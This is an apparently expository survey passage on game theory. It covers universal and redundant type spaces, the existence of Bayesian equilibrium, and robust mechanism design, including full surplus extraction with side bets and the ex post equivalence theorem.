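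Friedenberg and Meier (2017), in *The Context of the Game*, showed that such additions can change the predictions for the original types. The "context" is the shared history that leads players to rule out certain beliefs. Two people who have dealt with each other for years may both know that neither could hold a particular belief, but an economist studying them may not know this. The universal type space would seem to be the economist's most cautious choice, since it contains every type space without redundant types.

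### Pull-back and extension

Suppose a small type space embeds in a larger one, so that each original type has a counterpart with the same belief hierarchy. Friedenberg and Meier define two properties that the pair of spaces may have:

- **Pull-back:** in every Bayesian equilibrium of the larger space, the strategies of the original types form an equilibrium of the smaller space. The larger space then adds no new predictions about the original types.
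- **Extension:** for every equilibrium of the smaller space, the larger space has an equilibrium in which the original types do the same. The larger space then loses no predictions.

Without redundant types, pull-back always holds. The original types give probability 1 to one another, so what the added types do doesn't affect their expected payoffs. An action that is a best response for an original type in the larger space is therefore also a best response in the smaller one. An analyst who makes the opposite mistake, and rules out more types than the players do, may thus make some predictions that are not part of any equilibrium of the players' own type space, but won't miss any that are.

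An equilibrium may not extend to a larger type space. If the analyst keeps the original types' strategies, those types have no reason to change, because they think the added types don't exist. But the added types also have to respond to one another, and there may be no way for all of them to choose best responses at once.

### Added types with no equilibrium among themselves

The counterexamples in a 2008 draft of *The Context of the Game* can start from any game that has no equilibrium. In one simple game of this kind, two players each name a whole number. The player with the higher number gets 2 and the other gets 1, and both get 1 if they tie. Even if the opponent randomizes, a player can make the probability of winning as close to 1 as they like by naming a large enough number. In an equilibrium, both players would therefore have to win with probability 1, which is impossible.

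Suppose there is also a calm state, in which both players get 1 whatever they name. In the small type space, each player has only one type and is certain that the state is calm and that the other player is certain of it too. Every pair of strategies is then an equilibrium.

The larger space adds one type for each player, each certain that the state is the contest and that the other player is certain of this. The original types' beliefs haven't changed, but the larger game has no equilibrium because the game between the added types has none. The analyst therefore has no prediction, even for two players who know that nothing is at stake.

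The universal type space over these two states contains the added types, so it has no equilibrium for this game either, and in this sense it is too large. The analyst could remove the types that prevent an equilibrium, but which types those are depends on the game, while the universal type space depends only on the set of possible states. For example, the added types would not prevent an equilibrium if the contest had a highest permitted number.

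### Added types that believe in the original ones

Even if the larger game has an equilibrium, some equilibria of the smaller one may not extend to it. Suppose that each player can now pass instead of naming a number. A player's payoffs are:

| | Calm, other names a number | Calm, other passes | Contest, other names a number | Contest, other passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Name a number** | 1 | 0 | 2 if higher, otherwise 1 | 1 |
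| **Pass** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The original types are again certain that the state is calm. They have an equilibrium in which both pass and others in which both name numbers.

The larger space adds a doubtful type of each player. A doubtful type thinks two cases are possible, with probability 1/2 each: the state is calm and the opponent is an original type, or the state is the contest and the opponent is also doubtful. The larger game has an equilibrium in which everyone passes, because if the opponent passes, a player gets 1 from either choice in the contest and does better by passing in the calm state.

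Now suppose that the original types name numbers. A doubtful type gains 1 in the calm state by also naming a number, and cannot lose by it in the contest, so both doubtful types name numbers. Which number they name doesn't matter in the calm state, so they choose it based only on the contest. But the contest has no equilibrium. An analyst who uses the larger space would therefore conclude that the original types cannot both name numbers with probability 1, although they can in the smaller space.

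To keep both predictions, the analyst needs two copies of the original types. The members of one copy pass, and the doubtful types believe in that copy. The members of the other copy can name numbers without affecting anyone else, because only they believe in it. The copies are redundant types, so the universal type space merges them and is therefore too small to keep both predictions.

Friedenberg and Meier also suggest keeping the type space and finding the equilibria of every belief-closed subset separately. Interim correlated rationalizability doesn't need this change. They show that it has both properties whenever both games have rationalizable strategies. Rationalizability lets different types expect different things, but in equilibrium the doubtful types must correctly predict what the original types do, so the original types can't name numbers in one part of the analysis and pass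 in another.

### When equilibria do extend

The game with passing depends on the doubtful types believing in the original types but not the other way round. If the added types instead give probability 1 to one another, the larger space splits into two separate type spaces. Combining an equilibrium of each gives an equilibrium of the whole, so every equilibrium of the original space extends to the larger one, provided the larger game has an equilibrium.

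Mutual absolute continuity, a condition on type spaces with countably many types, guarantees a decomposition. It requires that if one type assigns positive probability to another, the second also assigns positive probability to the first. The original types assign probability zero to the added types, so under this condition the added types must also assign probability zero to the original ones.

A common prior that gives every type positive probability guarantees mutual absolute continuity, because two types then consider each other possible exactly when the prior gives their combination positive probability. A common prior alone is not enough. The game with passing has one, but it gives the doubtful types probability zero.

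One can also restrict the game to compact sets of actions and continuous payoffs. Every equilibrium then extends to a space with finitely many more types. As in the Selten game, the proof treats each added type as a separate player. It holds the original types' strategies fixed and applies an existence theorem for games with complete information. This result doesn't cover the number contest, because its set of actions has no upper limit. It also doesn't cover many auctions and voting games, because a small change in a bid or vote can change the outcome abruptly, although these games may still have equilibria.

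### Two actions and no equilibrium

A game with infinitely many types can lack a measurable Bayesian equilibrium even when each player has only two actions. In 2003 Robert Simon published a three-player example with a continuum of states. A strategy is measurable if, roughly, the set of types that choose any given action has a well-defined probability. Without that probability, an opponent cannot calculate an expected payoff.

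Hellman (2014), in *A game with no Bayesian approximate equilibria*, gave a shorter proof with a simpler game. That game doesn't even have a measurable approximate equilibrium, in which no type could gain more than some small amount by switching. Friedenberg and Meier (2015), in an *Online Appendix*, adapted Hellman's game. Two players each choose Left or Right, and both want their actions to match in the plus state and differ in the minus state.

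A type is an infinite sequence of plus and minus signs. A player of type + − − + … is certain that the state is plus and that the other player's type is the rest of the sequence, − − + …. A player of that type is certain that the state is minus and that the first player's type is − + …. The first sign therefore gives a player's belief about the state, the second gives the player's belief about the other player's belief, and so on.

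If the next type in the chain chooses an action with certainty, a type that starts with a plus chooses the same action and a type that starts with a minus chooses the opposite one. A type can therefore randomize only if the next one does. Under these payoffs, the probability that makes a player indifferent also differs between states, so two types that differ only in their first sign can't both be indifferent.

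Suppose that every sign comes from a fair coin toss, and let m be the probability that a type randomizes under a measurable strategy. Removing the first sign from each randomizing type gives a set of types that also randomize. Of two types that differ only in their first sign, at most one randomizes, so each type in the new set comes from only one in the old. Removing the sign therefore doubles the set's probability to 2m. Since the new set contains only randomizing types, 2m ≤ m, and m must be zero.

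Almost all types therefore choose a definite action, and changing any one sign reverses it. The strategy in effect has to tell whether an endless sequence contains an odd or even number of minus signs. No measurable strategy can do this, for the following reason:

- Changing the first sign turns the types that choose Left into types that choose Right. Both sets are equally likely, so each must have probability 1/2.
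- Swapping two signs in a sequence changes either none or two of its entries, so it doesn't change the action. By a standard result, the Hewitt–Savage zero–one law, a measurable set that is unaffected by such swaps has probability 0 or 1.

The game does have equilibria in non-measurable strategies, since each type has to predict only one other type. But the universal type space contains types who regard the opponent's signs as fair coin tosses, and these types couldn't calculate their expected payoffs under such strategies. Kojevnikov and Song note that Friedenberg and Meier used Hellman's example to construct a game with finitely many actions that has no Bayesian equilibrium on the universal type space.

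### Type spaces that guarantee an equilibrium

Hellman and Levy (2017), in *Bayesian games with a continuum of states*, identified a condition that excludes such cases. They consider type spaces in which every type puts all its probability on countably many states. The players' information links these states into common knowledge components, like the bridge and the mine in the decomposable investment game. Each component is countable and has an equilibrium, but it is difficult to choose an equilibrium for every component so that the combined strategies are measurable.

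This is always possible if the type space is smooth. A space is smooth if some measurable function assigns a label to every state so that two states have the same label exactly when they belong to the same component. For example, suppose the state is a real number. Player 1 learns how far it is above the nearest whole number below it, and player 2 learns only its distance from zero. Then 2.3 belongs to the same component as −2.3, 0.3 and 0.7. Every component contains exactly one number from 0 to 1/2, which can serve as the label.

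With labels, one can list the states of each component measurably and then apply one rule for selecting an equilibrium. Conversely, Hellman and Levy proved that for any structure of common knowledge that isn't smooth but can arise from the players' information, there are beliefs and payoffs with no measurable equilibrium. In the game with signs, two sequences belong to the same component if they become identical after removing finitely many signs from the start of each. A label therefore can't depend on any finite part of the sequence. Such a label, if measurable, has the same value for almost all sequences, so it can't distinguish the components.

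Smoothness also resolves a puzzle about common priors. In one of Hellman and Levy's examples, each player always narrows the state down to two equally likely possibilities. These pairs link the states into endless chains. In the chain below, player 1 can't distinguish 0 from 1 or 2 from 3, and player 2 can't distinguish 1 from 2 or 3 from 4. A common prior for this chain would have to make all its states equally likely, but infinitely many equal probabilities can't add up to 1. The players can also make a bet that every type expects to win:

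| State | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 2 pays player 1** | 3/4 | −1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | −3/4 | 7/8 |

If player 1 knows that the state is 0 or 1, she expects to gain 1/4, and if player 2 knows that it is 1 or 2, he expects to gain 1/8. Yet the whole space, a continuum of such chains, has a common prior, so no measurable bet attracts every type. This conflict doesn't arise in smooth spaces with a common prior, because almost every component has a common prior too. Hellman and Levy expect most economic models with a continuum of states to be smooth, since constructing one that isn't takes a conscious effort.

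Their theorem doesn't cover bidders who consider a whole range of valuations possible. For such models, economists usually rely on a 1985 theorem by Paul Milgrom and Robert Weber. It guarantees an ex ante equilibrium if payoffs are continuous in the actions and the common prior is absolutely continuous. This means that any event that would have probability zero if the types were independent also has probability zero under the prior. The condition holds for two bidders with imperfectly correlated, normally distributed valuations, but it fails if the bidders always have the same valuation, drawn from a continuum, because independent valuations would coincide with probability zero.

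*Bayesian games with nested information* (Jacobovic and Solan, 2024) covers some cases of this kind. It assumes that the players can be ranked so that each knows everything the next one knows. This stops Harsanyi's regress, because with n players the first n orders of belief determine all the others. With two players, for example, the better-informed one knows what the other believes, so guesses about those beliefs add nothing new. By approximating these beliefs with finitely many types, Jacobovic and Solan proved that at least an approximate ex ante equilibrium exists if the action sets are compact and payoffs are continuous.

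### Existence without a common prior

Kojevnikov and Song replaced Milgrom and Weber's condition on the prior with a condition on beliefs, called absolute continuity. It requires a single reference distribution under which the state and all types are independent. No type can assign positive probability to an event that has probability zero under this distribution. The reference distribution doesn't have to match any player's beliefs.

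Any beliefs over finitely many states and types satisfy the condition, whether or not they are consistent, and so do many inconsistent beliefs over a continuum. For example, suppose that two players' types are real numbers, and each player believes that the other's type is normally distributed around their own. If the players assume different variances, they have no common prior. But each belief has a probability density over the real numbers, so a normal distribution can serve as the reference.

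The proof uses a surrogate game in which the reference distribution is the common prior. The altered investment game, where a willing player 2 gives only probability 1/2 to player 1 being willing, illustrates how this can work. Let the surrogate prior make all types independent and equally likely. A willing player 1 really gives probability 0.8 to player 2 being willing and 0.2 to player 2 being unwilling. So we multiply player 1's payoffs against a willing player 2 by 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6, and those against an unwilling one by 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. If these payoffs were originally u and v, player 1 now expects

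½ × 1.6u + ½ × 0.4v = 0.8u + 0.2v,

as before. Doing the same for every type gives a game with a common prior in which all the best responses are the same. The differences in belief have become differences in payoffs.

When there is a continuum of types, the same method makes them independent, so the surrogate prior satisfies Milgrom and Weber's condition. Kojevnikov and Song proved that the original game has a Bayesian equilibrium if and only if the surrogate game has a Nash equilibrium for some suitable reference distribution. Existing theorems then guarantee a Bayesian equilibrium for a wide class of games, including some with discontinuous payoffs.

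The condition excludes the game with signs. Each type in that game is certain of a single type of the other player, so the reference distribution would have to give positive probability to each of a continuum of types, which no distribution can do.

### Why redundant types matter

Pull-back can fail when the larger space has redundant types. Friedenberg and Meier illustrate this with a game adapted from a 2007 paper by Eddie Dekel, Drew Fudenberg and Stephen Morris. Ann chooses Up or Down and Bob chooses Left or Right. Both consider two states equally likely, and this is common knowledge. Bob always gets 0, and Ann's payoffs are:

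| | Bob: Left | Bob: Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up in state 1** | 5 | 0 |
| **Up in state 2** | 0 | 5 |
| **Down in either state** | 3 | 3 |

If each player has only one type, Bob's choice can't depend on the state, so Ann expects 2.5 from Up however likely he is to choose Left. She therefore chooses Down in every equilibrium.

Now suppose Bob has two types. Ann is certain that he is type t in state 1 and type u in state 2, but both types still consider the states equally likely. They have the same belief hierarchy, and Ann's hasn't changed either. But there is now an equilibrium in which type t chooses Left, type u chooses Right, and Ann chooses Up, expecting 5, because she believes that Bob's type, and therefore his action, varies with the state.

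Ann and Bob have no common prior here, since they disagree about whether Bob's type is related to the state. But redundant types can also matter with a common prior. In the earlier game, α and β give a payoff of 1 for matching actions in state 1 and for different actions in state 2, while a safe action gives 0.6. Without further information, both players choose the safe action in every equilibrium. Now suppose that each player privately sees a fair coin toss, and that the state is 1 if the two coins match and 2 if they don't. A player learns nothing about the state from one coin, so the types "heads" and "tails" have the same hierarchy. Yet if both players choose α after heads and β after tails, both always get 1.

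In 2009 Qingmin Liu showed that, in general, a type space with redundant types is equivalent to one without them in which the state includes an additional variable that doesn't affect payoffs, such as the coins. Redundant types therefore represent signals that the analyst has left out of the description of the state. In 2006 Jeffrey Ely and Marcin Pęski had constructed richer hierarchies that keep some of this information. These hierarchies determine what players may rationally do if the players rule out unexplained correlation between the others' actions and the state.

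The redundant types in the game with passing serve a different purpose. The analyst adds a separate copy of the original types, and each type in the copy is certain that the other players' types are also in the copy. Adding such a copy to the game with Ann and Bob changes nothing, because Ann still faces a single type of Bob in each copy and chooses Down. The type space can represent a missing signal only if Ann gives positive probability to both types of Bob.

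Any equilibrium in which the players act on their belief hierarchies still gives an equilibrium of a space with redundant types, in which all types with the same hierarchy do the same thing. An economist's predictions from the space with redundant types therefore include all the hierarchy-based predictions. This helps only if such an equilibrium exists. Kojevnikov and Song show that, in a wide class of games, at least one does if the beliefs in the economist's type space are absolutely continuous. An economist who estimates such a model can then obtain valid confidence sets for the hierarchy-based predictions without computing equilibria for infinite hierarchies.

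### Keeping only what matters in one game

A type's belief hierarchy determines its interim correlated rationalizable actions, but in any one game it usually contains far more than the analyst needs. *Strategic Type Spaces* gives every type a shorter description, which depends only on the type's beliefs about the state and the other players' descriptions. If the descriptions also determine which actions survive each round of deletion, they form a strategic quotient. The universal type space is a strategic quotient, and in a game without uncertainty a single description is enough. Every finite game has a unique smallest strategic quotient, which records only which actions a type has left after each round.

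In one of the paper's examples, two players choose a or b. In the good state, both get 1 if they choose the same action and 0 otherwise. In the bad state, b is better whatever the other player does. A type deletes a in the first round if it gives the bad state probability above 1/2. In later rounds, it deletes a if it gives probability above 1/2 to the event that the state is bad or the other player has already deleted a.

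A type's description therefore only needs to record the round, if any, in which the type deletes a. Two types that assign the bad state probabilities 0.6 and 0.9 both delete a in the first round, so they have the same description even if their higher-order beliefs are completely different, whereas in the universal type space they are distinct.

In these descriptions, a type can stay at "both actions left" or move to "only b left", where it remains forever. The paper proves that for every finite game, a finite diagram of such states and moves, called an automaton, generates all the possible descriptions. This is mainly because players never regain an action. A player with four actions can lose actions at most three times, though any number of rounds may pass between losses.

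Some diagrams need separate positions for odd and even rounds of elimination while both actions remain. Suppose that in the bad state b is dominant for player 1 but a is dominant for player 2. In the first round, some types of player 2 are left with only a. In the second, types of player 1 who expect to meet them in the good state are left with only a, because they want to match. As this reasoning continues, player 1 can first be left with only b in an odd round, and with only a in an even one. The reverse is true for player 2.

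These descriptions aren't enough for Bayesian equilibrium. Both types of Bob keep both actions in every round, so they have the same description, but Ann chooses Up only if they act differently. The construction also depends on a round-by-round procedure, which equilibrium lacks. Ely and Pęski's version of rationalizability proceeds in rounds, but the descriptions would have to include information about correlation, and it is still unknown whether a finite amount would be enough for any given game.

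## Testing a mechanism on every type space, 1985 to 2005

In mechanism design, economists choose the rules of a game, such as an auction or a voting procedure, instead of taking them as given. They may be able to find rules that work whatever the participants believe about each other. Like Harsanyi's models, early models of mechanism design usually included a common prior known to the designer, and in 1985 it became clear how much a designer could gain by exploiting it.

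A mechanism is a set of rules that turns the participants' messages into an outcome. In a sealed-bid auction, the messages are bids, and the outcome specifies who gets the item and what everyone pays. A social choice function assigns one desired outcome to each profile of payoff types. The designer doesn't know the payoff types, so the rules have to give participants a reason to reveal them.

According to the revelation principle, the designer loses nothing by just asking the participants for their types. If a more complicated mechanism has an equilibrium that produces the outcomes the designer wants, the designer can instead ask each participant for their type and play that type's equilibrium strategy for them. Nobody gains by lying, because a lie only replaces their best response with another type's strategy.

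*Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (Novikov 2026) defines a stronger and a weaker sense in which truthful reporting can be optimal. In the stronger sense, it is a dominant strategy if the truth is at least as good as any lie no matter what the others report. In the weaker sense, it is Bayesian incentive compatible if the truth is at least as good on average, given a prior over the others' types.

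Suppose two buyers' values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the buyer with the higher report wins and pays half that report. If the other buyer is honest, a buyer with value v who reports r wins with probability r. The expected gain is r × (v − r/2), which is largest when r = v, so the mechanism is Bayesian incentive compatible. But a buyer with value 0.6 who is sure that the other's value is below 0.2 does better to report 0.2 and pay 0.1 instead of 0.3.

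In the second-price auction, it is a dominant strategy for buyers to bid what the item is worth to them. A lower bid changes a buyer's payoff only if it loses an item the buyer could have had for less than its value, and a higher bid does so only if it wins the item at a price above its value.

### Selling with a side bet

The example in this section has one item and two buyers, each of whom values it at 1 or 2. The common prior is:

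| | Buyer 2's value is 1 | Buyer 2's value is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer 1's value is 1** | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| **Buyer 1's value is 2** | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Each buyer thinks the other has the same value with probability 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. A second-price auction, with ties settled by a coin toss, sells the item for 2 if both values are 2 and for 1 otherwise, so the seller earns 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.4 on average. The item always goes to a buyer who values it most, so it is worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.6 on average to whoever gets it, and the buyers keep the remaining 0.2 between them. A buyer with value 2 gains 1 if the other's value is 1, which has probability 0.2, so the expected gain is 0.2. Economists call this an information rent, because the buyer earns it by knowing something that the seller doesn't.

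The seller could try to take the rent by charging a fee of 0.2 for reporting a value of 2. But a buyer with value 2 would then report 1 and win half of any ties with a buyer whose value is 1, for an expected gain of 0.2 × ½ × 1 = 0.1. So the seller also attaches a side bet to reporting 1, under which the buyer receives 0.1 if the other buyer also reports 1 and pays 0.4 if the other reports 2.

A buyer whose value really is 1 expects the bet to break even, since 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0. A buyer with value 2 has different beliefs and expects to lose 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.3 on the same bet, which is more than the 0.1 from lying in the auction. These are the buyer's total payoffs from the auction, the fee and the bet:

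| | The other reports 1 | The other reports 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Value 1, reports 1** | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| **Value 1, reports 2** | −0.2 | −0.7 |
| **Value 2, reports 1** | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| **Value 2, reports 2** | 0.8 | −0.2 |

Telling the truth is better than lying in both columns, so honesty is a dominant strategy for anyone who takes part. An honest buyer expects a payoff of 0 with either value, so buyers gain nothing from their private information and are just willing to take part. On average the fees bring in 0.2 and the bets bring in nothing, so the seller earns 1.6, the whole surplus.

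*Optimal Selling Strategies under Uncertainty for a Discriminating Monopolist* (Cremer and McLean 1985) gives conditions under which a seller can extract the full surplus even if a buyer's value depends on what the other buyers know. *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* (Cremer and McLean 1988) identifies exactly when this is possible for a single item. For Bayesian incentives, the condition is that no type's belief is a weighted average of the beliefs of the same buyer's other types. If one were, that type would expect to lose money on any bet that all those other types expected to lose money on, so the seller could not single it out.

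The example meets the condition because the two types' beliefs, 0.8 and 0.2, differ. Almost every correlated prior meets it if each buyer has the same finite number of types. Independent types never do, because all of a buyer's types then have the same belief.

The method also works with a continuum of values. *Robustness in Mechanism Design and Contracting* (Carroll, 2018) gives an example with two buyers whose values are each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The values are identical with probability 1/2 and independent otherwise. The higher bidder pays their own bid, and each buyer must also bet 1 that the two bids will be identical. Against an honest rival, an honest buyer wins this bet half the time, while a dishonest buyer has no chance of winning it. Lying therefore costs 1 in expectation, which is more than anyone could save on the item.

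### What the bet assumes

Now suppose that a buyer with value 1 thinks the other buyer is equally likely to have either value. The bet then costs the buyer ½ × 0.4 − ½ × 0.1 = 0.15 on average. Reporting truthfully is still better than lying, but staying away is better than either. If every buyer with value 1 believes this and the seller has set a minimum price of 1, the item goes unsold whenever both values are 1. Average revenue falls to 0.2 × 1.2 + 0.4 × 2.4 = 1.2, compared with 1.4 in the ordinary second-price auction.

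The bets also have to grow as the correlation weakens. If each buyer thought the other had the same value with probability 0.51, a buyer would win about 6 or lose about 6.25 on the smallest suitable bet, although the item is worth at most 2. A buyer who dislikes risk or has little cash would refuse it. *The relevance of private information in mechanism design* (Neeman 2004) describes earlier work by Jacques Robert, who showed that with risk-averse or cash-limited buyers, the seller's profit changes only gradually with the prior. Since buyers with independent values keep a rent, they must also keep one when their values are nearly independent.

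Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort reached a similar conclusion for buyers who collude. In the table above, two buyers with value 2 each end up with −0.2 if they report honestly. If they can enforce an agreement that both report 1, each gets 0.6 on average, with 0.5 from the coin toss for the item and 0.1 from the seller's side bet.

The economists who found these results didn't recommend such auctions. Preston McAfee and Philip Reny, who extended the method in 1992, wrote that the results "cast doubt on the value of the current mechanism design paradigm". Carroll thinks the results are useful mainly as a warning that theorists who want plausible answers must either assume independent types or limit the allowable mechanisms.

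Robert Wilson had criticized this reliance on shared beliefs in 1987, in *Game-theoretic analyses of trading processes*. He thought game theory was at its best when it analyzed the effects of trading rules, because those are common knowledge among traders. He thought it was weak when it also assumed common knowledge of one trader's probabilities for another's preferences. He expected the theory to become more realistic only as economists repeatedly weakened such assumptions. Economists now call this view the Wilson doctrine.

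Wilson's chapter also discussed whether familiar procedures perform well in a wide range of environments. One example is the double auction, in which both buyers and sellers make offers. A double auction can have the same rules for wheat and for shares, whereas in the side-bet auction the seller has to calculate the fee and the stakes from the buyers' beliefs.

### When beliefs reveal preferences

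Economists had assumed, without noticing, that a seller who learns a buyer's belief also learns how much that buyer will pay. Neeman traced full extraction to this assumption. In the example, a buyer who thinks the other buyer's value is probably 1 has value 1, and a buyer who thinks it is probably 2 has value 2.

The seller can learn each buyer's belief at no cost by offering them a choice between two bets on the other buyer's value. The first bet wins 1 if the other's value is 1 and loses 4 if it is 2, and the second does the reverse. A buyer with value 1 thinks the other's value is also 1 with probability 0.8, so they expect to break even on the first bet and to lose 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 3 on the second. A buyer with value 2 expects the opposite. Each buyer's choice of bet therefore reveals their value, and the seller can charge them all of it.

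A third type might have value 1 but believe, like the buyers with value 2, that the other buyer's value is probably 2. The seller can't use bets to distinguish this type from a buyer with value 2, because both expect the same result from every bet. If the third type wins the item with probability 0.1 and breaks even, a buyer with value 2 can copy its behavior and gain 1 more on each win. So the seller must either leave the buyer with value 2 a rent of at least 0.1 or sell to the third type less often.

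Neeman's own example is a public good, which benefits everybody once somebody has paid for it. Two people each value a bridge costing 0.75 at either 0 or 1, with equal probability, and either may refuse to contribute. If their values are independent, no mechanism that covers its costs on average can build the bridge whenever at least one of them wants it, because each would leave the other to pay.

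If each person thinks the other has the same value as they do with probability 2/3, a bet solves the problem. Neeman starts from a mechanism in which honesty is a dominant strategy. Under it, a person with value 0 expects to lose 1/6 and a person with value 1 expects to gain 2/3. The designer adds a bet that pays each person 1 if the other reports 0 and costs them 1.5 if the other reports 1. A person with value 0 expects to win 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 1.5 = 1/6 from the bet, and a person with value 1 expects to lose 2/3 × 1.5 − 1/3 × 1 = 2/3. Both types then break even in expectation, and the bridge gets built whenever it should.

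Neeman then adds people who have value 0 but the beliefs of someone with value 1. Suppose they are a quarter as common as people with value 1. If both participants reveal this belief, the designer knows only that each has value 1 with probability 0.8, independently of the other. This is the earlier case, in which each would leave the other to pay.

The consequences are worse in large groups. Neeman assumes that every belief assigns at least some minimum probability to every willingness to pay, and that the cost of the good rises at least in proportion to the number of people. Under any voluntary mechanism that covers its costs on average, the probability of providing the good then tends to zero as the group grows, even if people value the good far above its cost. Almost nobody's report has much influence on the decision in a large group, so most people can individually claim to value the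 good at nothing without noticeably reducing the chance that it is provided.

Neeman's result assumes a common prior, risk-neutral people and no collusion, so it doesn't depend on the earlier objections. But it raises the question of how often beliefs reveal preferences. One can turn any model where they do into an arbitrarily close model where they don't, by giving each type a small chance of having different preferences with the same beliefs. Neeman credits this argument to Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris.

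Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, considered families of priors that include every weighted average of their members. Suppose beliefs reveal preferences under one prior but not under another. Any average of the two gives the second prior's types positive probability, so the seller can't extract the full surplus. Full extraction is therefore the exception in such a family. It looked typical in earlier work because economists had fixed the number of types, and an average of two priors usually has more types than either.

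*Beliefs, Payoffs, Information* replies that the answer depends on how one measures what is typical. It considers models with finite-dimensional type spaces in which people derive their beliefs from their information. If those beliefs cover a rich enough set of things, models where beliefs reveal preferences are typical in a topological sense. Neeman's practical point still holds despite this disagreement. A designer who relies on the bets has to be confident that nobody combines a familiar belief with an unexpected preference.

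### The ex post equivalence theorem

*Robust mechanism design* (Bergemann and Morris 2005) turned Wilson's criticism into a test of whether a mechanism works on every type space. The designer is assumed, as usual, to know which payoff types each person might have and how payoffs depend on them. But the designer doesn't know what people believe about one another, so the paper allows any beliefs.

Let θᵢ be person i's payoff type and θ₋ᵢ the payoff types of everyone else. Person i's payoff from outcome x is uᵢ(x; θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ), so it may depend on what others know. The social choice function f selects the outcome f(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ). In a type space, each type also has a belief about the others, which assigns probability b(θ₋ᵢ) to each θ₋ᵢ.

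The interim incentive constraint applies to each type, given its own belief. For every alternative report θᵢ′, it requires

Σ b(θ₋ᵢ) × uᵢ(f(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ); θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ) ≥ Σ b(θ₋ᵢ) × uᵢ(f(θᵢ′, θ₋ᵢ); θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ),

where each sum runs over the others' possible payoff types. The left side is the expected payoff from honesty, and the right side is the expected payoff from reporting θᵢ′, if everyone else is honest.

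The ex post incentive constraint contains no beliefs. It requires

uᵢ(f(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ); θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(f(θᵢ′, θ₋ᵢ); θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ)

for every θᵢ, θᵢ′ and θ₋ᵢ. Honesty is then an ex post equilibrium. Even after learning everyone's payoff types, nobody would wish they had lied, provided the others were honest.

The theorem is that a social choice function satisfies the interim constraints on every type space if and only if it satisfies the ex post constraints. It addresses whether honesty is one equilibrium, which Novikov calls partial implementation. Eliminating unwanted equilibria is a separate problem, which Bergemann and Morris (2009) take up in *Robust Implementation*.

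One direction follows by averaging. If the ex post constraints hold, we can take any type, multiply the inequality for each θ₋ᵢ by the probability b(θ₋ᵢ) that the type assigns to it, and add the results. The sum is that type's interim constraint, and the inequality keeps its direction because probabilities are never negative. The type's belief doesn't have to be correct or come from a common prior.

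For the other direction, suppose the interim constraints hold on every type space. For any person i and any combination θ₋ᵢ of the others' payoff types, there is a small type space in which each of the others has only one type, with the payoff type given by θ₋ᵢ, and person i has one type for each of i's possible payoff types. All of person i's types are certain of θ₋ᵢ, so each sum in the interim constraint has only one term, with probability 1, and the constraint is the ex post constraint for θ₋ᵢ. Since i and θ₋ᵢ were arbitrary, all the ex post constraints hold.

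In the second-price auction with two buyers who each value the item at 1 or 2, this means checking what a buyer would do if certain that the other's value was 1, and if certain that it was 2. An auction that passes both checks also passes for a buyer who thinks the odds are 80:20 or 50:50. The theorem covers every belief hierarchy in the universal type space, but no one has to write the hierarchies out.

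The same reasoning applies to participation. If people are free to stay out and the designer wants everyone to take part on every type space, the mechanism must leave nobody with a loss, whatever the others' payoff types are. The side-bet auction satisfies all the ex post constraints on honesty but fails this test, because a buyer with value 1 loses 0.4 when the other's value is 2.

### Dominant strategies and private values

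Ex post equilibrium requires honesty to be a best response only to other people's honesty, not to every possible report. The difference matters if one person's payoff depends on another's information. Suppose two collectors each have a private appraisal of a painting, and each values the painting at their own appraisal plus half of the other's. The collector with the higher report wins and pays one and a half times the lower report.

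Suppose both collectors report honestly and their appraisals are 4 and 2. The first gets a painting worth 4 + 1 = 5 for a price of 3. The second could win only by reporting more than 4, and would then pay 6 for a painting worth 2 + 2 = 4. In general, a collector who wins gains their own appraisal minus the other's, so they want to win exactly when their own is higher. Honest reporting is therefore an ex post equilibrium.

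Honest reporting isn't a dominant strategy, however. If the second collector's appraisal is 0 but they report 3, an honest first collector pays 4.5 for a painting worth 4, and would have done better to report less than 3 and lose.

This can't happen with private values, where each person's payoff depends only on the outcome and their own payoff type. The ex post constraint then depends on the others' reports but not on their true payoff types. Since the constraint holds for every θ₋ᵢ, honesty is a best response to any reports by the others, true or false. So with private values, honesty is an ex post equilibrium exactly when it is a dominant strategy. A designer who wants the same social choice function to work in Bayesian equilibrium on every type space therefore needs honesty to be a dominant strategy.

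Requiring dominant strategies may sacrifice little if the designer cares only about average payoffs. *Wherefore BIC = DIC?* (2026) studies when a designer can replace a Bayesian incentive compatible mechanism with one in which honesty is a dominant strategy. The replacement must preserve each type's interim payoff and the expected social surplus. The paper calls a domain "universally robustifiable" if such a replacement always exists, for every finite set of outcomes and every independent prior that gives each type positive probability.

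The two auctions at the start of this section illustrate such a replacement. When the winner pays half of their own report, a buyer with value v has an expected payoff of v × (v − v/2) = v²/2. In the second-price auction, the winner pays the other buyer's value, which also averages v/2, so the expected payoff is again v²/2. The same buyer gets the item in both auctions, but the winner's payment in a particular case differs. If payments are part of the outcome, the auctions therefore implement different social choice functions, so one can pass Bergemann and Morris's test while the other fails it.

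### Separable environments

A designer often cares about a decision, such as who gets the item, but not about the payments. Each profile of payoff types then has many acceptable outcomes. On a given type space, the designer can choose payments, including side bets, to suit the beliefs in it. This freedom might make the interim constraints easier to satisfy than the ex post ones.

With a particular prior, it does. In the original example, the seller could even give the item to the buyer who valued it less. The seller would first use large bets to learn both beliefs, and so both values. But this is impossible on a type space where a buyer with value 1 and a buyer with value 2 have the same belief. Let q₁ and q₂ be their probabilities of winning and p₁ and p₂ their expected payments. Honesty requires

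q₁ − p₁ ≥ q₂ − p₂ and 2q₂ − p₂ ≥ 2q₁ − p₁.

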